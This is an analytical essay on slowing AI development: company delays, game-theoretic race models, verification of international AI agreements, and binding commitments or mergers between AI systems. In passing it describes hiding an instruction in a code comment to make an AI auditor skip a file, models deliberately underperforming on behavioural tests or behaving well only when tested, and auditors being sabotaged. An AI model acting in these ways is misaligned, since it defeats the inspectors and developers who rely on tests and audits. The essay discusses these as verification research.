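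Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) reproduces his explanation that the delay gave the company time to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions), and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

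Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Moving staff is a more convincing sign of restraint than endorsing an essay, because those staff could have been improving the next model.

The delay is hard for outsiders to judge because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The author still believes the company moved something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Through that risk, a government was already making Anthropic's word more reliable.

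Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as his company would accept alone. One would expect this gap from a developer that wants more restraint but fears falling behind. The gap fits either game, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that bound everyone.

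### Which limit to agree on

Even companies that trusted one another would have to choose a limit. Amodei prefers a waiting period and wants the authorities to be able to block the training or release of unsafe models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different rule in November. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) explains that companies would agree not to take their models below a certain perplexity score until they could monitor them well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions.

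OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI has decided to publish its own scores over time, though this may help competitors.

The two rules would affect companies differently. A fixed score would stop the leader first and let others catch up until they reached the same limit, while a waiting period would let the leader keep going, pausing after each major advance. Companies might therefore all prefer some limit to none but disagree about which one, like the friends choosing between a film and a football match.

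Pachocki also concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and keep racing. There is no binding agreement on the measure, and his proposal does not name a first threshold.

Antitrust law makes agreement harder because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that companies could begin work on shared standards without waiting for an antitrust exemption. They may both be right, since sharing safety methods is less likely to cause legal trouble than agreeing to delay products.

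### Where a government can compel developers

AI companies, unlike states, have a common power over them, so the US government could restrict two of them without their having to trust each other. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls. US officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

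The EU AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission fine companies that supply general-purpose models in the European Union up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so a $1 million penalty would matter mainly through the bad publicity it brought.

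Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI. Amodei asked Congress for such a limit, arguing that only legislation could ensure that most companies complied. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

Freedom Bunker quotes an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also predicts that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers will protect incumbents. The first complaint is an old objection to Hobbes, whose subjects gain protection from one another by submitting to a ruler they cannot control. Limiting the regulator's powers and allowing appeals to a court would reduce that danger, but might slow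 the regulator's response to a real emergency.

### Between governments

The EU AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and no authority has power over the American and Chinese governments. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. Alberto quotes Trump in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and maintain American dominance.

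China has some reason for suspicion. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while maintaining the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues in its essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. An offer to slow down together looks less attractive to the side that would have to stay behind. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan this way when it rejected it.

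The two governments did take a smaller step in late September. The White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Reuters reported that the governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI. A hotline does not limit what anyone builds, but it can help a government avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, which is useful in either game.

The United States might be able to slow down without a deal with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Chinese developers can copy proven methods, train on the outputs of American models and use similar data more cheaply. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would have about six months less of new work to learn from.

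If this is right, a leader that slows down alone is at less of a disadvantage than the usual models suggest, because its delay also slows the follower. But holding back releases only delays a model's public debut. Limiting the computing power that American companies may use would slow development itself, and ChinaTalk expects that to shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks a lead of this size gives too little time. He expects making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing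 the lead.

Such a costly signal would reassure China only if Chinese officials could see that American companies had stopped and believed they would not restart soon. Lifland's plan therefore makes most sense if both governments are in an assurance game. If China would prefer to race while America waited, America would find this out only by giving China time to catch up.

Britain has also tried to bring governments together. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good purposes.

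Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Waiting for others makes sense in either game, but if every government waits, none will act first. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

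### Whether there is a dilemma at all

If faster progress is good for everyone, competition that prevents companies from slowing down is useful. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. If he is right, a one-year delay could mean that many people die of diseases AI would have cured.

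A prisoner's dilemma between companies can also be good for other people. Two petrol stations would both earn more if they agreed to raise their prices, but each can gain customers by charging less, and drivers benefit when the agreement fails. AI companies might likewise use a joint slowdown to spend less on research or keep out new competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. The companies' wish to slow down therefore doesn't prove that the public should want them to.

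Unlike price cutting by petrol stations, however, competition in AI could endanger the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the British government's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If the danger is serious, even people who never buy an AI product have an interest in restraint. Two governments could each want to win and both end up worse off, so Trump's remark about winning does not refute this point.

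Other critics accept that the race is harmful but, like Palladium, think that talking about it helps create it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American–Chinese struggle partly to the belief that whoever first develops AI with human-level general abilities will win. The Fortune commentary *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* accuses Amodei of encouraging an arms-race narrative abroad while emphasising safety at home.

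This criticism is strongest in an assurance game, where a rival's promise to win makes a government less confident that the rival would ever slow down. It explains less about competition between companies, which would compete for customers even if nobody mentioned China. In September several company leaders began to talk publicly about slowing down together, but Anthropic and Google kept releasing new models that autumn.

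## AI as a verifier of agreements

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's delay, and OpenAI did not know what its rivals were doing when it paused. Verification, or finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, would have provided some evidence in both cases. It might also let some promises hold without a common power, by removing the suspicion that Hobbes thought made them void.

### How much detection is enough

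Verification deters cheating by making it riskier. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a party gains *g* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *L* if the others catch it. If the others catch cheating with probability *q*, the party does at least as well by keeping the agreement when *qL* is at least (1 − *q*)*g*, which means *q* must be at least *g*/(*g* + *L*).

When the gain from cheating, *g*, is 10 and the penalty, *L*, is 30, the probability of detection, *q*, has to reach 0.25 to deter cheating, so inspectors can miss three violations out of four. If cheating brings a decisive lead worth 200 and the penalty stays at 30, *q* has to reach 0.87. Inspectors who are good enough to enforce a fishing quota could therefore do almost nothing to deter violations of a ban on superintelligence.

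Slow violations are easier to deter because inspectors get more chances to notice them. If inspectors have an independent 25% chance of noticing a violation each month, they will catch 90% of violations that take eight months but only 44% of those that take two.

False alarms weaken deterrence. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse one in ten honest parties, and each party accused suffers the same loss of 30. An honest party now loses 3 on average, so in the first example *q* has to rise from 0.25 to 0.325. An AI monitor that caught more cheats but also accused many more honest parties could weaken an agreement.

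Evidence alone may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, evidence of a violation has to lead to a penalty. Between rivals with no agreement, evidence can even make a race worse.

### Inspections that reveal too much

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Letting a rival inspect everything would remove this fear, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because thorough inspections also reveal things the rival could exploit, such as the layout of a base or the weaknesses of an army.

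Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. Suppose inspections have to catch 87% of violations, but any inspection that catches more than 70% would leave the inspected state dangerously exposed. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, so they would go on arming.

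Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible in their model, however strong the temptation to cheat. The state that might arm could open itself up enough that its rival would be certain to notice a violation at once. The rival would then be no worse off militarily than without a deal, because it would see the same build-up begin and could respond in the same way.

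Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the American government, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

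The theory may overstate the importance of verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that adversaries must first be open to a deal in principle, and that each wants the best terms for itself.

Verifying agreements about AI involves a trade-off between transparency and secrecy. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals fairly little, but checking what they are computing could expose a company's models, its customers' data or a government's military work. AI could help states monitor one another remotely by searching satellite images for undeclared data centres, but a system that did this well might also find missile launchers. A confidential inspection would avoid exposing such secrets if the inspector could answer one question and reveal nothing else.

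### Confidential audits by an AI system

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Suppose two governments have agreed not to train models above a certain size. An audit of one of them could work like this:

1. The governments agree on the questions, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit, and on how much detail the answers may contain.
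2. Experts from both sides examine the auditor and install it on computers that neither government can secretly alter.
3. The inspected government gives the auditor its records, including code and logs of what each chip did. The auditor asks for anything that seems to be missing.
4. The auditor sends both governments the same report, which answers the agreed questions and notes what it could not establish.
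5. The governments confirm that the operators have erased the records and everything the auditor derived from them.

A human inspector would remember what he had seen. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that computer code has an advantage because both sides can read all of it beforehand and confirm that it keeps and transmits only the agreed answer. This argument is convincing for a short program that adds up computing time, but less so for a large AI model, whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading it. The governments would have to choose between a simple program they can check and a more capable AI auditor that might notice something they had not thought to ask about.

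The inspected side could also hand over false records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes preventing this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but if anyone changes the data later, the string no longer matches. Verified equipment in the inspected data centre would produce commitments while the chips were working. The inspected side would later bring its records to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Software there would check the records against the commitments, then check them for violations.

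The neutral site also protects the inspecting side's secrets. A test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the test in advance could train a model to pass it.

Parts of this already work. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run a demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which the participants inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Such exchanges use confidential computing, features in existing chips that let a computer process data without exposing it to the other parties. Harack thinks this is probably secure enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

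### Checking limits on AI development

An agreement to limit AI development would probably rely on controlling chips, because they are physical objects and algorithms are not. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into watching what known chips do, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips.

New AI chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore count most new AI chips as they were made.

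Hidden chips are harder to track. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

Satellites can find large data centres. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. The estimate that detection works down to 10,000 H100s rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a site with 10,000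 to 100,000 H100s if a government were hiding it.

When a data centre's location is known, the difficulty is finding out what its chips are computing. Inspectors could attach devices that record the data passing between chips or meters that measure their power use. They could also repeat part of a declared training run on trusted machines and check whether the results match. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use. However, the computer operators in that work were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise a training run as something else.

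*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, devices that record data traffic, power and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent methods each caught 60% of violations, together they would catch about 94%, enough to meet the demanding 0.87 condition, which none could meet alone. But a cheat will look for the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. For example, three excellent methods of monitoring known chips would not reveal a secret data centre.

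The reports differ in what they assess, but their estimates of readiness fit together fairly well.

| Method | How ready it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Need little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Accomplices may stay loyal or lie well |
| Cloud companies' records of chip use | Usable now (Ansari) | They leave out chips that firms run for themselves |
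| Devices attached to existing chips or networks | Possibly built and installed within months (Harack and colleagues) | Probably easy to evade without much more research (Baker and colleagues) |
| New counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely (Ansari, from an earlier estimate) | Older chips would lack them |
| Rules on all computing in data centres | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Governments have to want it |

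Inspectors' wages are a small part of the cost of verifying an agreement. Coe and Vaynman consider the budget for monitoring negligible compared with the cost of arming. Circuits to count a chip's work might take up less than 1% of an H100, according to Ansari, but owners might have to replace chips that are too insecure to monitor. Checks could also slow down the computers. Harack and colleagues expect governments to bargain over how much speed, money and secrecy to give up for more certainty.

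Some engineers have started building verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification devices and publish the failures. Amodo sells hardware engineering and benefits from optimism about the field, so the published failures of Lucid's devices may be more informative than either company's plans.

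### Who checks the auditor

Two governments that rely on an AI auditor still need reason to trust the auditor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, would have AI systems read developers' code for signs of banned research. Inspectors would have to make sure that the review took place every time, that nobody could trick the reviewing system, and that the system was not sabotaging the review. For example, a developer might try to trick the system by hiding an instruction in a code comment to skip the next file.

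Each government could bring its own AI auditor and compare the answers. This would help against a deliberate backdoor in one auditor, but two auditors built from similar models might overlook the same violation. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that can withstand highly capable AI adversaries.

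The hardware raises the same problem, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore favour simple monitoring devices that rivals could make together in older factories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers without a processor that both sides trust. The method is not meant to find undeclared computers.

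### What inspectors cannot read from a model

Nuclear inspectors can often settle a question by measuring something. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent measurement. An inspector could copy all of a model's weights and still not know how it would behave in a crisis. Researchers are trying to work out what the weights do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Two parties may be able to rely on reading each other's code if the programs are short, but not if they are large models. Behavioural tests have a weakness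 too, because a model might deliberately do badly on them.

Agreements that limit how much computing a developer uses are easier to verify than agreements about what a model will do. But the limit may fail to achieve its purpose, because a developer could prove that it had obeyed the rule and still have built a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Hiding smaller projects

Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a cheater has to hide. Suppose they cut the amount needed for a dangerous model to a third every year. A project that initially needed 100,000 H100s would need about 11,000 after two years and about 1,200 after four. Satellites would have a good chance of finding a project with 100,000 H100s but would probably miss one with 1,200. New counters inside chips would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, and by then a violation might need only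 a small number of chips.

Banning research on better algorithms would slow this down, but such a ban is hard to verify. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could find every such group of chips. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

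Advanced AI would weaken that approach by replacing the researchers. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. If AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only 20 people, the chance would fall to 18%. Inspectors would first have to find the AI systems, but Scher notes that close surveillance of them would then raise fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

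### After a violation

The penalty, *L*, matters as much as the chance of detection. At a detection chance of 90%, deterring a violation worth 200 requires a penalty of at least 22. If a government could gain a decisive lead before anyone acted, and nobody dared to punish it afterwards, *L* would be zero and only certain detection could deter the government. An auditor that reported the violation early would give other states time to respond, but it would not give them a reason to accept the losses that responding would involve.

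Baker and colleagues separate detection from enforcement. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. Five of the council's members can veto a penalty, including the United States and China, whose compliance would matter most in an agreement on AI.

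## Binding commitments between AI systems

People can change their minds after making a promise, and Hobbes didn't think they could assure one another that they wouldn't. He wrote in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Some game theorists and AI researchers think AI systems could give that assurance, because a program acts as its code directs and another program can read that code before dealing with it. If AI systems were unable to break their agreements, nobody would have to punish breaches.

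### Cooperating with a copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the prisoner's dilemma so that each player submits a computer program that chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each program can read the other before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits a different program, Tennenholtz's program defects and that player gets at most 1. So two selfish strangers who will never meet again can cooperate, which they could not do in the ordinary game.

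This partly answers Skyrms's worry that the Foole is right among people who know each other to be self-interested. Tennenholtz's players may know that about each other, but each also knows what the other's program will do.

The result assumes that the program a player shows is the program that acts. In Tennenholtz's model, the players give their programs to a shared computer, which runs them. If a player could show one program and then use another, showing it would bind the player no more than a spoken promise. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, asks where commitment devices come from, which is a large part of the problem for rivals with no common power over them. Such rivals might use jointly guarded computers like those proposed for confidential audits, but they would first have to agree to build them.

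The program is also brittle. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to break it. Replacing "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect" with "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" breaks it too. The two versions have the same purpose but defect against each other because their texts differ. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but two companies that write complicated systems years apart probably can't.

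A looser comparison is easier both to satisfy and to fake. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Proving what the other program will do

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and four colleagues proposed one in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a false statement can't be proved.

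It is harder to see why two copies of this program would cooperate, because each seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on forever. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, avoids this endless chain. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then by the theorem the system can prove the statement.

If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This conditional can itself be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and the programs find the proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that this still works when the programs check only proofs up to a fixed length, as long as the limit is high enough.

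The outcome depends on whether a program searches for a proof of cooperation or of defection. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, because the same reasoning now produces a proof of defection. This is odd, since the rule sounds more trusting than one that requires a proof of cooperation.

Extra spaces in a program do not matter here, since they do not affect what anyone can prove about its behaviour. In practice, though, proofs about the systems people build are hard to find. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

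### Simulating the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that does not rely on proofs. With a small probability, such as 0.1, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the result.

Two such programs would simulate each other forever if each did not have a one in ten chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Because of that chance, the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies its move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate and get 3 each.

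A player who always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 4 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.3. He would do much better to submit the same program and get 3. Oesterheld's program loses little against a player who always defects, averaging 0.9 instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting.

The method works like tit for tat, with a simulation in place of the previous meeting. At these payoffs, defecting brings no gain as long as the program simulates at least one time in three. This matches the weight of 1/3 that neighbours in the repeated dilemma had to give their next meeting.

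The original version can fail with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program has to simulate two others, so if programs have a 0.1 chance of skipping this step, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average and the number can grow without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study ways to fix this. Simulation also requires a complete working copy of the other system, which a company or an army may be unwilling to hand over.

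### Too many possible deals

Programs that read each other can make cooperation stable, but they can do the same for a great many other arrangements. Tennenholtz proved that his method supports any outcome the players could reach that gives each of them at least what he could secure if the others tried to hurt him. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a similar result for conditional commitments in general between two players. (Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the original one was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.)

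In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1 by defecting. Suppose the first player's program cooperates 60% of the time if the second player always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If the second player accepts these terms, the first gets 3.4 on average and the second gets 1.8. The second player would prefer the 3 from mutual cooperation, but he has no reason to refuse, because 1.8 is better than 1. The first player could cooperate as little as one time in three, which would give him about 3.67 and leave the second with exactly 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

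If both players submit programs that require a payoff of 3.4 for their own player, the terms are incompatible and both players get 1. They would get the same payoff in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, even though they can now trust each other's promises completely. Their problem is now choosing an agreement rather than keeping one, as with the friends who disagree about whether to see a film or a football match.

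Xiong argues in a preliminary draft that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always lead the players to an efficient outcome, one in which no player could do better without another doing worse. A shared protocol would help a great deal, but rivals would have to agree on which one to use. There may also be several efficient outcomes, which can favour different players.

### Why better bargainers might still fail

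In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that even very intelligent systems may not settle such disputes easily. He imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis with a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev, and thinks they could still have failed to settle it. Each would understand every possible deal, but that understanding would not determine which deal both sides should accept.

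Torges illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In one set of experiments, average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western university students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Someone used to even splits might refuse an offer that the proposer considered normal. Two AI systems that learned to bargain in different training environments could clash in the same way. A system might hold to its standard even when refusal means war, because a reputation for accepting bad offers would invite more of them.

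The systems could also disagree about facts. If one believes its threat is credible and the other believes it is a bluff, both may stand firm. They could try to agree on a rule for fair division, or on a shared starting estimate of the odds, but any rule they pick will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. Torges allows that reasonable systems might talk it through, but he doesn't think anything in their development guarantees it.

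He suggests that developers settle the matter earlier, while they are still unsure whom each rule would favour. They could train their systems to be compatible or build a single system together. This seems promising for companies of similar strength, but less so for governments that already know who is ahead, as the dispute over the Baruch Plan shows.

Openness can also help when parties fail to agree because they hide their strength, fearing that a rival will exploit the information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes programs that disclose private information only if the other program has made a suitable commitment in return. An AI system could then reveal the state of its forces to a counterpart whose code prevented it from using the information in an attack. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such commitment devices allow fully efficient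 deals without a mediator. Like Tennenholtz's result, the proof assumes that the devices are available.

### Racing to commit first

When several deals are possible, the player who commits first has an advantage. A player who publishes the 3.4 program before his rival has submitted anything leaves the rival to choose between 1.8 and 1. In 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo named the resulting problem the commitment race. He worried that AI systems might commit before they had learned much about each other or thought through the consequences, because waiting would let someone else commit first.

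Suppose each player can either rush to publish the greedy program or wait. If neither rushes, they settle on 3 each. A player who rushes alone gets 3.4 and leaves the other with 1.8. If both rush, there is a 40% chance that they publish at the same moment and get 1 each, and otherwise each is equally likely to be first. Each then gets 1.96 on average. Rushing is therefore better whatever the other does (3.4 rather than 3, or 1.96 rather than 1.8), although both would prefer that neither rushed. Binding commitments let the players escape the original prisoner's dilemma, but the choice of whether to rush is a new one.

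Rushing would stop being dominant if simultaneous demands were more likely or more damaging. If the chance of a collision were 60%, two players who both rushed would average 1.64, and each would do better to give way. Torges notes that a clear order of play removes the danger of a collision, because whoever goes second adapts. The worst case is a close race between developers who each fix their system's demands before seeing the other's.

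A system could try to protect itself by committing never to give in to demands from a rival that raced to commit first. If everyone knew this in advance, nobody would gain by rushing. But a rival might bind itself before learning of this commitment, and then neither could yield.

### Merging into a joint successor

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), that two AI systems might avoid repeated bargaining by merging into one. He compared AI systems to companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Trade brings repeated costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. A merger avoids some of these costs, but the combined company then has to keep managers and staff working for its owners rather than for themselves.

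AI systems could avoid that second problem by jointly building a successor whose goals were a weighted average of their own, then giving it everything they knew and owned. They would have to check the successor only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing system is running, since that system may have something to hide. He concluded that a whole society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

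The handover of assets resembles Hobbes's covenant to create a sovereign, and it has the same weakness, because whichever system gives up its assets first depends on the other to follow. The two could transfer their assets in small steps so that neither ever risks much, but some assets, such as control of a nuclear arsenal, may be hard to divide.

Dai later used an imaginary war to explain why rivals need such an arrangement. Country A would have a 0.9 probability of beating country B, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten faces. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway with the same 0.9 chance of winning. B's overall chance of being conquered would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. If B valued its independence at more than $10 trillion, it would do better to fight at once. B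 could instead surrender in return for compensation for giving up its one-in-ten chance of winning, but A could take the compensation back after taking over.

A joint successor could enforce the lottery because it would control both armies, leaving A nothing to attack with. However, an ordinary successor might not hold the lottery. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Suppose their successor would have an 80% chance of achieving the paperclip goal or a 78% chance of achieving the staple goal. If it gave the two goals equal weight, it would always make paperclips, so the staple-maker would never agree to merge.

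A coin toss would give one system a 40% chance of success and the other a 39% chance, which both might well prefer to a war. But a successor that maximised the equally weighted average would make paperclips without ever tossing the coin, because that would score slightly higher. The two systems would therefore have to build a successor that obeyed the result of the toss even when its own calculation favoured something else. Dai took this as a sign that standard decision theory, which describes how one individual should choose, may not suit an agent that represents several parties.

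Different beliefs can also block a merger. In his other example, two AIs are each 90% sure they know the combination to a safe, but they have different combinations in mind. Each thinks its own is worth trying. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination only a 45% chance and might try neither, so both AIs would refuse to merge.

### Objections about neural networks

Dai's proposal assumes that an AI system has a utility function, a precise ranking of outcomes that someone could copy out and average with another system's. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and nobody has found such a function written inside one. Defenders reply that two systems could negotiate a compromise in words and train a successor to follow it. They also expect developers to favour designs that coordinate well, since those would have an advantage. Both replies are reasonable, but training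 a successor to follow a compromise does not prove that it will, so merging would lose the easy check that made it attractive.

A related objection is that AI systems would learn little about each other's intentions from reading weights, just as arms inspectors would learn little from reading them. Critics compare it to two people trying to establish trust by exchanging brain scans. AI systems could instead test copies of each other, since they are much easier to copy than people, but a system that could tell a test from a real encounter might behave well only in the test.

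Two AI systems could make a deal binding with a short program rather than a neural network. They could negotiate freely, then put deposits under the control of the program, which both could read and which would pay out according to fixed conditions. Programs of this kind, called smart contracts, are already used for digital money. They suit commerce better than disarmament because they need reliable evidence of a breach, and they can take the offender's deposit but can't stop an attack.

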